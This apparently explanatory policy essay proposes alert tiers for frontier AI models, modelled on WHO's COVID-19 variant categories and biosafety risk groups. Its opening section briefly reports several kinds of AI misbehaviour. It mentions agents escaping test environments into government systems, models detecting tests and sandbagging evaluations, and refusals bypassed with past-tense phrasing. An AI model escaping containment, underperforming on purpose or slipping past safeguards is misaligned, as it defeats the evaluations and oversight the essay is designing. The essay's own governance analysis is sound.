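# Alert categories for newly released frontier AI models: how to define, trigger and revise them

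## What an alert category for an AI model is

An alert category for an AI model is a published rating of how much concern the model warrants, with recommended actions for governments, companies and the public. The idea comes from older systems. The World Health Organization (WHO) sorted variants of the COVID-19 virus into classes of rising concern, and laboratory safety officers have long sorted microbes by how dangerous they are.

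The need for such a rating is clearest in the first week after a release. When a company releases a model that is better than its predecessors at, say, biology or breaking into computers, most of the evidence about its dangers comes from the company's own tests. A regulator, a bank's security team, a health ministry and rival developers must all decide whether to change anything, and they can easily reach different answers from the same limited evidence. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, calls this the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may lock in measures that don't work, while those who wait for conclusive data leave people exposed. The UK Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view in *Guardrails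 for growth* (2026), saying that the most capable models are advancing faster than anyone's ability to manage the risks. The committee pointed to recent incidents in which AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human help, broke out of test environments and got into government systems.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at the time of their release. An alert tier is one category in the system for rating them. A false alarm is a rating that is too high, which holds back useful products and makes people less likely to believe the next warning. A missed alarm is a rating that is too low, or one that is correct but comes too late to help.

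### The five parts of an alert system

*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025), a memo from an Oxford meeting of experts from government, industry and academia, describes tiers as categories based on expected harm that specify in advance which responses apply to which systems. A rating needs a response attached because without one it is only an opinion about the model. The response should be set in advance because officials who choose it after seeing the rating are exposed to the pressure of a big launch. A complete system has five parts: the thing rated, the criteria, the trigger, the attached actions and the review.

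Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the program that turns inputs into outputs, from a system, which combines one or more models with other components such as a chat window. The same model may be used in a chat product with strict filters and in an agent that can browse the web and run code. These products pose different dangers, so an alert category has to state which one it covers and whether it assumes that the filters work. It should probably also name the kind of danger, because, as *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) points out, both the severity of the risks and the evidence for them differ from one area to another. A single category for the whole model could hide a serious finding in biology if the findings in other areas were reassuring.

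The criteria are the conditions a model must meet to be placed in a tier. Developers mostly write them as capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards. Caputo and colleagues prefer to use estimates of expected harm wherever possible, because you can know that a model is able to do something dangerous without knowing how likely or severe the harm would be.

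A trigger is the evidence or event that moves a model into a tier. It might be a test result, a confirmed case of misuse, or a finding by outside researchers. Some schemes, including Google DeepMind's, add an early-warning threshold, a lower level of ability that starts the response before the model reaches the capability threshold. According to *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of how models handle risky biology questions, Gemini 3 Pro reached the company's alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons but stayed below its "Critical Capability Level". Google put precautionary measures in place anyway.

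*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), from the Chinese research institute Shanghai AI Laboratory, attaches an unusually simple set of actions to its three zones. Green-zone models go into routine use with continuous monitoring. Yellow-zone models need stronger protections and a controlled release. For red-zone models, the developer suspends development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk. All the models the laboratory tested in 2025 were green or yellow.

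The developer takes every one of those actions, which is typical. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), the evaluation group METR compared the policies of twelve companies. Nearly all the shared elements, such as protecting the model from theft or halting a release, are for the company itself to do or arrange. An alert tier also has to make clear to the bank and the health ministry what changes for them.

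The last element is review. A provisional rating is a tier that someone assigns on incomplete evidence, with a date by which they must confirm or change it. Without that date, provisional ratings tend to become permanent because nobody revisits them. Caputo and colleagues want developers to classify a system repeatedly, from before training begins until after release. Reviewing the rules is separate from reviewing the ratings. METR found that all twelve companies had provisions for updating their policies, but a company can keep its policy current while its rating of a particular model becomes outdated.

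### Four scales that look alike

Numbered or coloured levels turn up all over safety work, and they don't all measure the same thing.

A hazard scale grades how dangerous something is in itself. A bottle of poison, for example, carries the same skull and crossbones whether it is in a locked cupboard or on a kitchen table.

A containment scale grades the protections around a hazard. Biosafety levels, for example, describe a laboratory's doors, airflow and working practices. Some AI developers have copied this format. *BioTIER* reports that Anthropic applied "ASL-3-equivalent" measures (ASL stands for AI Safety Level) to its model Claude Opus 4.8. The number describes the protections around the model, but it is easy to misread as a grade of how dangerous the model itself is.

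An event scale, like an earthquake scale, grades something that has already happened. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes China's national guidelines, which sort security incidents involving generative AI into four levels of severity. Such a scale is useful to emergency services, but it doesn't rate a dangerous model that hasn't caused harm yet.

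An urgency scale, such as the one used for storm warnings, grades how soon and how forcefully people should act. A moderate storm arriving in an hour can deserve a higher-level warning than a violent one expected in five days, and a forecaster who issued a top-level warning for a storm that then turned away may still have been right. The "yellow lines" in the Shanghai framework, which Zhang and colleagues describe as early-warning indicators, fit this kind of scale.

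Alert tiers for AI models mainly rank urgency. They draw on judgments about hazard, containment and past events, but can't simply copy any of them. A very dangerous model that only a few vetted people can use may need less urgent action from the public than a moderately dangerous one that anybody can download. Designers blur these scales. For example, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a November proposal for US government hazard levels, bases its levels on both nuclear hazard categories, which grade danger, and biosafety levels, which grade containment.

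### Three systems to learn from

WHO's categories for virus variants are the closest existing equivalent to alert categories for AI models. During the pandemic, new variants appeared faster than anyone could study them, and health authorities needed to know which ones deserved attention. WHO used three categories, from lowest to highest: variant under monitoring (VUM), variant of interest (VOI) and variant of concern (VOC). WHO could move a variant up or down as data came in.

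Laboratory biosafety uses two separate scales. Risk groups 1 to 4 rank microbes by the danger they pose to people and the community, while biosafety levels 1 to 4 rank laboratories by their containment measures. The scales are easy to confuse because they use the same numbers. They are separate because risk depends on the work as well as the microbe. For example, growing a pathogen in bulk is riskier than examining a small sample.

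AI developers have written their own tiers since 2023, under names such as "High" and "Critical". This is the only one of the three systems designed for AI models, and the only one in which the organisation assigning the grade usually makes and sells what it grades.

### What the evidence looks like

Most of the evidence behind a tier comes from evaluations, which are systematic assessments of what a model can do, how it behaves or what effects it has. An evaluation may be a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a score), a red-teaming exercise in which people try to make the model misbehave, or a trial with human volunteers. Any of these can mislead. For example, Bengio and colleagues describe a study of models that developers had adjusted to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe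 medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models.

Safeguards are measures against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model. They include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, watching for suspicious accounts, and securing the computers that hold the model. Safeguards need testing as much as the model does. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past some models' refusals by putting a harmful request into the past tense. If a model's low tier depends on its safeguards, the tier is only as reliable as the evidence that those safeguards work.

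Uplift is how much a model improves a person's ability to do harm, compared with the tools they already had. Researchers can measure it by giving the same task to two groups, one with the model and one with, for example, only an internet connection. The result depends heavily on what the model is compared with. OpenAI's policy, as METR quotes it, compares a model's help to novices with the tools available in 2021. If the comparison were instead with the previous year's AI models, measured uplift could stay small every year while the harm a novice could do kept growing.

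Marginal risk raises the same difficulty for releases. It is the risk that a model adds to the existing risk, which includes the risk from rival models. It is worth considering because keeping a model off the market achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already free to download. But as Bengio and colleagues warn, small additions compound. Suppose each of ten successive releases raises the yearly chance of a serious attack by a tenth of its previous value. After all ten, the chance is about 2.6 times what it was at the start (1.1<sup>10</sup>), yet an alert system based only on marginal risk could rate each model as a minor concern.

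An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Parameters are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. Access to them lets researchers inspect the model and lets people with little money adapt it to their own language or trade. It also lets users remove the safeguards with some extra training and run the model where nobody is watching. The rating of an open-weight model has to be right before release because the developer can't recall the model afterwards. If a closed model, which users reach only through the company's own service, is rated too low, the company can at least partly repair the mistake by adding filters or switching the model off.

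### How far the comparison with microbes goes

AI models resemble viruses in several ways. They come in families, with updates, smaller editions and adapted copies descended from the same original, so someone has to decide when a descendant is different enough to need its own rating. Early evidence is poor for both. Popular models also spread widely. A few underlie products in health care, finance and education across many countries, and a fault in one can appear at once in every product built on it.

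The first difference between AI models and the virus variants that WHO was tracking is control. Nobody made the variants or could hold one back for two months of tests, but a company can test a model, delay it, offer it to a few customers or never release it. Leading developers also run internal models that are more capable than the ones they sell, as Bengio and colleagues note, so an alert system for AI could start before the public is exposed. Governments could also act in that period. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would let the government block dangerous models. The drawback is that an alert system would depend on the developer, which knows the most about the model and has the most to lose from a high rating.

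Virologists identify a variant by its genome and give it a new name if the genome changes enough, but an AI model can become more capable without any change to its parameters if someone connects it to better tools or lets it spend more computing power on each answer. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a chosen set of examples, does change the parameters, and any skilled user can fine-tune an open-weight model. The danger also depends on the user, so Caputo and colleagues want ratings to take account of what malicious actors are able to do. A rating that was accurate in March can therefore be too low by September even if the developer has released nothing new.

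The last difference is that some AI models can tell a test from real use, whereas a virus in a dish behaves the same way whoever is looking at it. Bengio and colleagues report that this ability has become more common. In experiments, models have also performed below their real ability on evaluations, which researchers call "sandbagging". Testers may also fail to find the prompt or tool that brings an ability out. A model that completes a dangerous task has the ability, but a model that fails may still have it. Placing a model in a low tier therefore requires more evidence than a low score.

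## How WHO sorts virus variants

When scientists first detect a new variant of SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, their main evidence about it is its genetic sequence. The sequence shows how the virus has changed but not whether it will make people sicker, which can take months to find out. WHO therefore can place a variant in its lowest category on suspicion, but reserves the highest for variants whose harm experts have assessed with some confidence.

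### From a swab to a category

The process starts when a hospital or public health laboratory reads the genome of a virus from a patient's swab and uploads it to a shared database such as GISAID. WHO depends on what countries upload. When WHO (2025) assessed the variant NB.1.8.1 in May 2025, it had 518 sequences from 22 countries. Only three of WHO's six regions were sharing sequences consistently, and there were no sequences of this variant from Africa or the Eastern Mediterranean.

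Next, somebody has to notice that a group of sequences looks unusual. *An early warning system for emerging SARS-CoV-2 variants*, by Subissi, von Gottberg and colleagues, describes how WHO's experts compare new sequences with the original virus of 2019 and check the mutations against a running list of those that probably matter, for example because they help the virus spread or escape antibodies. The experts look most closely at the spike protein, which the virus uses to get into cells. The list is useful because the same mutations keep arising independently in different lineages, the branches of the virus's family tree. A government can also report a variant to its WHO country or regional office.

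The variant Theta got scientists' attention because it had several of the top-ranked worrying mutations, but it barely spread. According to Subissi and colleagues, nobody can establish from genomes alone that a variant is a variant of concern (VOC).

The Technical Advisory Group on Virus Evolution (TAG-VE), which began as a working group in June 2020 and became a formal advisory body in November 2021, makes the assessment. Its members look at how quickly cases are growing and where, how often infected people pass the virus to others in their household, whether more patients are being hospitalized, and how many people are catching it despite vaccination or an earlier infection. They choose a category by the Delphi method, in which experts typically give their judgments separately, see how the rest of the group answered, and revise over several rounds. This makes it harder for one senior or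 loud member to sway the group. By late March 2022 there were eight variants of interest and five variants of concern.

Countries supply the data, an expert group assesses it, and WHO announces the result. An AI developer often does all three for its own model.

### What each category requires

WHO's *Updated working definitions and primary actions for SARS-CoV-2 variants* (2023) sets out the criteria now in force. They use three kinds of evidence: genetic change, growth advantage, and a harmful effect, assessed by experts, on disease severity, health systems or vaccine effectiveness. A variant has a growth advantage when it makes up a growing share of infections, which can happen even while total infections fall.

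| Category | Genetic change | Growth advantage | Assessed harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| VUM | Suspected to affect how the virus behaves | Early signals; one WHO region is enough | Still unclear |
| VOI | Predicted or known to affect how the virus behaves | In more than one WHO region, with a rising share and rising cases, or other apparent effects that suggest an emerging global risk | Not required |
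| VOC | Same as VOI | Same as VOI | At least one of: worse disease; a strain on health systems that calls for major public health interventions; significantly weaker vaccine protection against severe disease. Experts must have moderate or high confidence |

Both lower categories can rest on predictions about the virus. A VOI must be growing, but its mutations need only be "predicted or known" to affect how the virus behaves. A variant can be classed as a VOI without evidence that it puts more people in hospital.

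WHO can also list a variant as a VUM when there are too few sequences to tell how fast it is growing. The variant must have an unusually large number of mutations at sites that antibodies recognise, and it must be spreading within communities in at least two countries over a period of two to four weeks. Evidence of this spread could include cases with no link to travel, or traces of the variant in waste water. The exception makes sense because VOCs arrived in sudden large jumps during the pandemic, although scientists had expected gradual evolution. *Surveillance for variants of SARS-CoV-2 to inform risk assessments* recounts that nobody had predicted these jumps or could have predicted them.

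The lowest category, VUM, implies little harm. BA.3.2, for example, is a heavily mutated VUM, but Gavi, the vaccine alliance, reports that it had no sustained growth advantage over any other circulating variant when WHO evaluated it in December 2025. It was better at evading antibodies but may have been worse at infecting cells.

The criteria for a VOC are much stricter. If one small study suggested that a variant was deadlier, but the experts had low confidence in it, the variant would stay a VOI. WHO's first definitions had only two categories, and its *COVID-19 Weekly Epidemiological Update* (2021) explained that the bar for a VOI was low so that surveillance would catch anything potentially important, while the bar for a VOC was high so that countries wouldn't waste limited resources on noise.

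### How WHO grades its own certainty

A category is a single label, so WHO explains it in a risk evaluation that covers the variant's growth, escape from antibodies, and severity. Experts grade each of these for the level of risk and for their confidence in that assessment. The grades below for two variants come from WHO's *EG.5 Initial Risk Evaluation* (2023) and its evaluation of NB.1.8.1.

| | EG.5 (August 2023) | NB.1.8.1 (May 2025) |
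|---|---|---|
| Growth | Moderate risk, high confidence | Moderate risk, low confidence |
| Antibody escape | Moderate risk, low confidence | Low risk, low confidence |
| Severity | Low risk, low confidence | Low risk, low confidence |
| Overall additional risk | Low | Low |
| Category | VOI | VUM |

Both variants were growing fast. EG.5 went from 7.6% of sequences worldwide to about 17% in four weeks, and NB.1.8.1 went from 2.5% to 10.7% over a similar period. The evidence for EG.5's growth was stronger, because several groups of experts had estimated it in several countries and regions, with consistent results. NB.1.8.1 had only just begun to expand, and there was so little sequencing that its percentages fluctuated. WHO had low confidence in EG.5's antibody escape because the result came from a single laboratory, which had used pseudoviruses (stand-ins that carry the variant's spike protein)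 instead of the live virus.

A "low" severity grade from WHO can mean only that no warning sign has appeared in limited data. When WHO graded NB.1.8.1, nobody had published a study of how patients infected with it fared. Routine hospital data showed no sign of worse disease, but countries had been reporting much less of that data. WHO still graded the severity risk "low", with low confidence.

The same thing happened with the newest variant on the list, PJ.2.1. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* puts its additional risk at low "with low confidence", and says there isn't enough clinical data to tell whether it causes more severe disease. That is an honest summary, but the low confidence is easily lost when others report it. Hindustan Times' *New COVID variant Perijove detected across 18 countries; WHO reports low risk* (2026) leaves it out of the headline.

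WHO grades a variant's additional risk by comparing it with variants already circulating, so a low grade means that the variant adds little to the present danger, not that the disease is mild. WHO grades the overall risk of COVID-19 separately, and its *COVID-19 Global Risk Assessment* (2026) put that risk at moderate as of 30 July 2026. A variant of interest can also have a low additional risk, as EG.5 did, because growing quickly is enough to qualify.

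These evaluations also list the studies that are still missing. For EG.5, WHO asked countries for growth data and sequences within one to four weeks, laboratory tests of antibodies against the live virus within two to four weeks, and a comparison of severity within four to twelve weeks. It described these timeframes as estimates that would vary with a country's capacity. The evidence about severity, which matters most, comes last. WHO also undertakes to revise its evaluations regularly, but it sets no date on which a rating lapses if it never receives the studies, so the ratings are not quite provisional.

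### What the categories ask people to do

Each category comes with recommended actions for WHO and its member states. The scheme does not penalize countries that ignore them.

A VUM requires little work. A country that finds one tells WHO and uploads complete genome sequences with the accompanying information. WHO tracks the variant's spread and characteristics.

For a VOI, WHO also asks countries to send details of the cases, investigate in the field, test the virus in the laboratory (or ask WHO for help) and share samples. Laboratories can only compare results properly if they are working with the same virus. WHO compares the variant's risks with those of other variants and, if necessary, coordinates laboratory work between countries.

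A country's work increases most when WHO designates a variant of interest (VOI), while there is still time to learn about the variant. A variant of concern (VOC) adds less. Countries should report the first VOC cases or clusters under the International Health Regulations, the agreement that governs how they notify WHO of health threats, and continue the field and laboratory work where they have the capacity. WHO announces the designation to governments and the public, and checks whether its own guidance needs to change.

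Nearly every item on these lists is about gathering information. They include nothing about masks, school closures or travel bans, and no instructions for hospital managers or the public. In 2021, WHO advised basing any change in public health measures on detailed local data. This is sensible because the same variant can overwhelm hospitals in one country and pass almost unnoticed in another with more immunity. But it means governments have to choose measures themselves, often in a hurry. If an AI alert included only data-gathering steps for governments, the bank's security team would likewise have to work out its own response.

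### The European version

The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC), the EU's disease agency, works closely with WHO and uses the same three names. Its criteria list strength of evidence separately. The evidence that a variant's mutations matter is weak for a VUM, low to moderate for a VOI, and moderate to high for a VOC. The expected effect on infections in Europe is "unclear" for a VUM, "possible" for a VOI and "likely" for a VOC. For a VOC, a risk assessment must also confirm, with moderate or high certainty, that the variant causes more severe disease, threatens health systems or weakens vaccines.

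This is easier to use than WHO's definitions, where the reader has to work out the same ordered levels from words like "suspected" and "predicted or known". It also helps two experts who place a variant in different categories find the row where they differ.

ECDC is more willing than WHO to rely on forecasts, since its grid requires a *predicted* growth advantage at every level, including VOC. Like WHO, it uses the top category only after harm is confirmed.

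The two agencies can also disagree about whether to rate a single lineage or a group. In August 2023 WHO made EG.5 a VOI. A day later, ECDC (2023) gave the same category to a group of related lineages, including EG.5, that shared the mutation F456L. ECDC reasoned that these lineages were all growing quickly and that the mutation was probably the cause. It cited the mutation's rapid rise in European samples, a slight increase in signs of community spread, and a preliminary laboratory study suggesting that F456L helped the virus escape antibodies. It found no evidence that the group met any of the VOC criteria.

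One advantage of rating the whole group was that it covered FL.1.5.1, a less common member that a rating for EG.5 alone would have missed. FL.1.5.1 had an estimated growth advantage in the United States of 1.67 a week, compared with 1.38 for EG.5, though these estimates are quite uncertain. Variants that share a mutation can still spread differently. Another member of the group, FE.1, came close to dominance in Brazil in May 2023 but never became common globally.

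AI regulators would face the same choice with a popular open-weight model. They could rate each adapted copy separately or rate everything descended from the model as a group. Rating the group, as ECDC does, looks better suited because people can make copies far faster than anyone can test them. The group rating would need exceptions for copies that tests have shown to be different.

### The list as of December 2026

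| Variant | Category | Date of designation |
|---|---|---|
| JN.1 | VOI | 18 December 2023 |
| KP.3.1.1 | VUM | 19 July 2024 |
| XEC | VUM | 24 September 2024 |
| LP.8.1 | VUM | 24 January 2025 |
| NB.1.8.1 | VUM | 23 May 2025 |
| XFG | VUM | 25 June 2025 |
| BA.3.2 | VUM | By December 2025 |
| PJ.2.1 | VUM | November 2026 |

The entries from JN.1 to XFG come from WHO's *Coronavirus (COVID-19) variant data*, which dates its VOI list to 2 December 2024 and its VUM list to 4 September 2025. BA.3.2 and PJ.2.1 are later additions. WHO removes variants from its current lists as they become less common, so some of the older ones may no longer be listed. None of the variants here is a VOC.

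WHO designated the variants from JN.1 to XFG between three and seven months after the earliest known sample of each. PJ.2.1 took about as long. Savenko (2026), in the Russian-language article *WHO rated the risk from PJ.2.1 as low, why monitoring continues*, dates its earliest sample to 25 May and WHO's first evaluation to 19 November. By 8 November the database held 722 PJ.2.1 sequences from 18 countries. ECDC also listed the variant as a VUM on 30 November, although only four countries in its area had enough data to estimate the variant's share.

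Even a dominant variant can now stay in the lowest category, VUM. XFG was still a VUM in December 2025, when it typically made up 70 to 80% of sequences in most regions, according to WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2025). Since November 2024 WHO has written risk evaluations for VUMs as well as VOIs, because fewer and fewer variants were meeting the VOI definition. WHO can also raise a variant to a higher category. It made BA.2.86 a VUM in August 2023 and a VOI later that year, after the variant's share of global sequences rose from 1.8% to 8.9% in about a month, according to CIDRAP's *WHO upgrades BA.2.86 to COVID-19 variant of interest as US proportions grow*.

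### What an AI system could copy

The easiest feature to borrow is probably the comparison with variants already circulating. WHO assessed whether NB.1.8.1 was worse than LP.8.1, the most common variant at the time, rather than how dangerous it was in absolute terms. A rating for a new AI model could likewise name the strongest models already available and report how they and the new model did on the same tasks. A health ministry could then see whether anything had changed since last month.

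Like any rating of marginal risk, this one would miss small additions that compound. WHO partly addresses this by also grading the overall danger from COVID-19. An AI alert system would likewise need two ratings, one for the danger a new model adds and one for the danger from all the models already available.

AI developers' tiers could benefit most from stating confidence alongside risk. A rating of "moderate risk, low confidence" calls for more tests quickly, while "moderate risk, high confidence" calls for acting on the results. Grading confidence separately also makes it possible to require strong evidence for the most disruptive tier but not for lower ones, as both WHO and ECDC do.

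An alert system for AI models shouldn't copy WHO's practice of grading a risk "low" when hardly anyone has studied it. No company profits when a virus variant goes unstudied, but an AI developer could profit a great deal from skipping a difficult biology test, or running it badly, if the model then received a "low" grade with a warning about confidence. It would be safer to mark the risk "not yet assessed" and put the model under monitoring until someone has tested it properly.

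WHO's bottom tier carries few obligations. When a variant becomes a VUM, its host country only has to submit a report and some uploads, so WHO can be wrong about a variant like Theta or BA.3.2 without doing much harm. At an equivalent tier for AI models, the developer might share its test results with government evaluators and give them access to the model, while outside researchers report anything strange to a common database. The release would go ahead. If the bottom tier held up a launch or frightened off customers, developers would fight every designation, and officials would start waiting for proof before using it.

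## How biosafety risk groups are assigned

Unlike WHO's variant categories, which cover a single virus and use new evidence about each variant, laboratory biosafety covers thousands of microbes, most of them familiar for decades. Its main purpose is to decide, before people start working with a microbe, what protection they need, and that decision starts with the microbe's risk group.

### The four groups

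The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) defines the groups in its guidelines for genetic research. Every institution that receives NIH funding for such research must follow them.

| Risk group | Disease in healthy adults | Prevention or treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No association with disease | Not applicable |
| 2 | Rarely serious | Often available |
| 3 | Serious or lethal | May be available |
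| 4 | Likely to be serious or lethal | Not usually available |

*Comparison and Analysis of Biological Agent Category Lists* (Tian and Zheng, 2014) lists the NIH risk groups of many well-known microbes. Dengue virus is in group 2, the tuberculosis bacterium in group 3 and Ebola virus in group 4.

These short definitions leave out transmission, but NIH accounts for it in a note on the upper two groups, reproduced in Tulane University's *Classification of Human Etiologic Agents on the Basis of Hazard*. Group 3 means a high risk to the individual but a low risk to the community, while group 4 means a high risk to both. Other countries weigh slightly different factors. ABSA International, the association of biosafety professionals, also mentions the range of hosts a microbe can infect in its *Risk Group Database*.

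A pathogen's risk group depends partly on the world's defences, because the assignment takes treatment into account. If a good vaccine were developed against a group 4 virus, there would be less reason to keep it in group 4, even though the virus itself hadn't changed. The same could apply to an AI model that is good at finding software flaws, since it is less dangerous if defenders can fix the flaws quickly.

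Risk groups are a crude measure. They describe an agent's effect on a healthy adult, so they don't account for people who are more vulnerable because of pregnancy, illness or medication. They usually cover a whole species, although NIH makes exceptions for particular strains. For example, NIH puts Junin virus, which causes a haemorrhagic fever, in group 4 but its vaccine strain in group 2.

### Why a group 3 virus doesn't always need a level 3 laboratory

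HIV is in risk group 3, but work with it often does not require a laboratory at biosafety level 3.

A hospital technician who tests a patient's blood for HIV can work at level 2, which NIH recommends for all human blood samples. A researcher who grows the virus in laboratory quantities, concentrates it or does anything that might produce droplets can stay in a level 2 room, but must add the practices and equipment of level 3. A company that produces HIV in industrial volumes needs a full level 3 facility. The virus is the same in all three places, but the precautions depend on how much of it there is and how easily it could get into somebody's body.

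The level can also be higher than the group. Dengue virus is in group 2, and scientists can grow it at level 2, but NIH recommends a higher level for experiments that infect animals with it.

The scientist leading a project looks up the microbe's risk group, then considers details such as how many particles it takes to infect someone, how the microbe spreads, how long it survives outside a host and what the staff will do with it. The scientist then proposes a level of containment, and for many experiments the institution's biosafety committee has to approve it. In its official rules, NIH describes risk assessment as "ultimately a subjective process".

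Regulators sometimes skip the second step and tie the containment level directly to the risk group. For example, the bacteria that cause scrub typhus and murine typhus are rated group 3, and all infectious work with them requires level 3 containment. *Laboratory-acquired Scrub Typhus and Murine Typhus Infections* (2018) reviews infections that laboratory workers caught and argues that some tasks, such as growing small amounts at low concentration, could safely be done in a safety cabinet at level 2. *Biosafety and biosecurity requirements for Orientia spp. diagnosis and research* (2019) also argues for moving the scrub typhus bacterium to group 2. Matching the level to the task seems more careful, because lowering the group changes the starting point for every task, including the dangerous ones.

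### Lists that disagree

The EU has its own list of microbes in a worker-protection law, *Directive 2000/54/EC* of the European Parliament and Council (2000), and China has another. Tian and Zheng found that the NIH, EU and Chinese lists agreed on most microbes. The table gives some of the disagreements as they stood in 2014. China's group 1 is the most dangerous, so the table reverses China's ratings to match the American and European order.

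| Microbe or disease | NIH | EU | China (converted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Rabies | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Dengue | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Eastern equine encephalitis | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Yellow fever | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Kyasanur Forest virus | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Some other entries in the 2014 comparison have since changed. For example, NIH moved West Nile virus to group 2 in 2024. According to a university summary, UMBC's *2024 Changes to the NIH Guidelines* (2024), the agency did this to match the containment advice in the main US biosafety handbook.

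Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. The EU's group 3 includes microbes that may spread through the community, whereas NIH describes the community risk in group 3 as low. China's most dangerous group includes microbes that nobody has found in China, which may explain a few of its higher ratings. This criterion is reasonable because an unfamiliar disease can spread further in a population without immunity. WHO advises countries against copying each other's classifications for this sort of reason. Local conditions seem less likely to explain why Europe and the United States rate anthrax differently.

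Lists made for different purposes also disagree. Anthrax is only in group 2 on NIH's list, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts it in Category A, its top class of bioterrorism threats. Biosafety officers worry about accidents in the laboratory, while biodefence officials worry about someone releasing the microbe on purpose. They therefore consider how easy it is to spread and how much panic it would cause. Tian and Zheng describe an EU formula for scoring this threat:

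T = (B × M × A × D) − Tr + C

B is a base score that partly reflects how common the disease is in Europe. M is the death rate, A and D are the microbe's ability to spread as an aerosol and between people, Tr is the availability of drugs and vaccines, and C is how easily someone could produce the microbe. An AI model could likewise be harmless with honest users but very useful to an attacker, so an alert system would probably need separate ratings for accidents and misuse.

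### New and engineered microbes

A list has to be based on what is already known. The EU's 2019 amendment, available in the EUR-Lex legal database, describes the European list as covering microbes "known to infect humans". A virus newly found in a bat has no record of human cases, so there is little basis for assigning it a group.

NIH addressed this gap in a draft policy intended to replace its guidelines. Its *Request for Comment* (2026) warns that a microbe doesn't belong in group 1 just because it isn't in groups 2 to 4. Under the draft, if a new microbe has neither a group nor a recommended containment level, scientists can't start work until NIH has chosen a level and the local committee has approved the project. WHO also advises laboratories to treat samples from an unexplained outbreak as potentially infectious, which is more cautious than its "low" severity grades for barely studied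 variants.

Engineered microbes are also difficult to classify because their genetic material may come from several sources. In its current guidelines, NIH suggests starting with the highest risk group among those sources. The scientist then considers how much each source contributed and what each sequence does, assuming at first that the sequence will work as it did in the original microbe. The draft policy adds an explicit check for sequences that are more dangerous together than apart, because combining them could make the new organism riskier than any of its sources.

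A microbe's parentage can also make it look more dangerous than it is. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework enables reproducible biosafety level assignment* (2026) gives the example of modern lentiviral vectors, which genetic engineers build from viruses such as HIV to carry genes into cells. These vectors can't reproduce, so the parent virus's risk group is a poor guide to their risk.

NIH has an unusually specific rule for influenza, whose genome comes in separate segments. Under the draft, containment for a virus made from several strains must match the risk group of the strain that supplied most of its segments. This is easy to check, but a single segment could greatly affect the virus's risk. NIH therefore requires an enhanced form of level 3 containment for any virus with genes from any of a few especially dangerous strains, including the 1918 pandemic virus.

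AI developers also make models from other models, by fine-tuning them, merging them or training one on another's output. A regulator could start by giving the new model the rating of its most dangerous ancestor, then lower the rating if tests justified it. A rule based on which ancestor contributed most would be risky, since a small amount of extra training can remove a model's safeguards.

### Why WHO moved to assessing the work

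In earlier editions of its biosafety manual, WHO sorted microbes into risk groups and laboratories into levels. It came to think this had misled people into matching each risk group to the laboratory level with the same number. In its *Laboratory biosafety manual, 4th edition*, published in 2020, WHO instead asks laboratories to assess the risk of their work case by case.

To assess the risk, staff estimate how likely it is that someone will be exposed to the microbe or that it will escape (unlikely, possible or likely), and how bad the consequences would be (negligible, moderate or severe). They combine the two estimates into a risk level. For example, a possible exposure with moderate consequences is a medium risk, and a likely exposure with severe consequences is a very high risk.

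The manual includes examples for a microbe that spreads through the air and infects people at a low dose, but responds to treatment.

| Procedure | Likelihood and consequence | Risk before precautions | Risk after precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic test on an inactivated sputum sample | Unlikely, negligible | Very low | Very low |
| Looking at sputum under a microscope | Unlikely, moderate | Low | Very low |
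| Growing the microbe on a solid surface to test antibiotics | Possible, moderate | Medium | Low |
| Growing less than 50 ml to study the strain, including resistant strains | Likely, moderate | High | Low to medium |
| Growing more than 10 litres to infect animals through the air | Possible, severe | High | Medium |

The first row and the last would look the same under a single risk group. *An 8-step procedure-specific risk framework* makes the same point about tuberculosis. The bacterium is far less likely to infect anyone when it is in a sealed culture than when a technician breaks up concentrated clumps of it with sound waves, which can throw particles into the air.

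The manual has three sets of precautions. Core requirements apply to all work, and WHO expects them to be enough for most clinical and diagnostic laboratories. Riskier work needs "heightened control measures", which a laboratory chooses to suit the danger, and a very small amount of work needs "maximum containment measures". ABSA International's *Summary of Changes to the World Health Organization Laboratory Biosafety Manual* matches the heightened measures to the old levels 2 and 3, and the maximum measures to level 4.

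Cost was part of the argument, because if every task with a group 3 microbe requires a level 3 laboratory, a country that can't afford one may be unable to test its own patients. Excessive precautions can also make work less safe. *The Biosafety Research Road Map* (2023), from a project by WHO, the World Organisation for Animal Health and the think tank Chatham House, warns that unnecessary measures can overburden and distract staff, and that unsound ones can give them a false sense of security.

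WHO also wanted laboratories to pay more attention to their workers, whom risk groups do not take into account. A review of recent laboratory infections had found that human factors, rather than faulty equipment, caused most of them. The manual describes even the best laboratory as "only as good as its least competent worker".

### The case for keeping lists

Assessing every task separately takes time and expertise, and careful people can disagree. WHO accepts that results may vary considerably between laboratories. Anyone can look up a risk group in a minute, and an inspector can check it as quickly. It is much harder to prove that a laboratory's own assessment was careless, especially if the laboratory had a reason to want a low rating.

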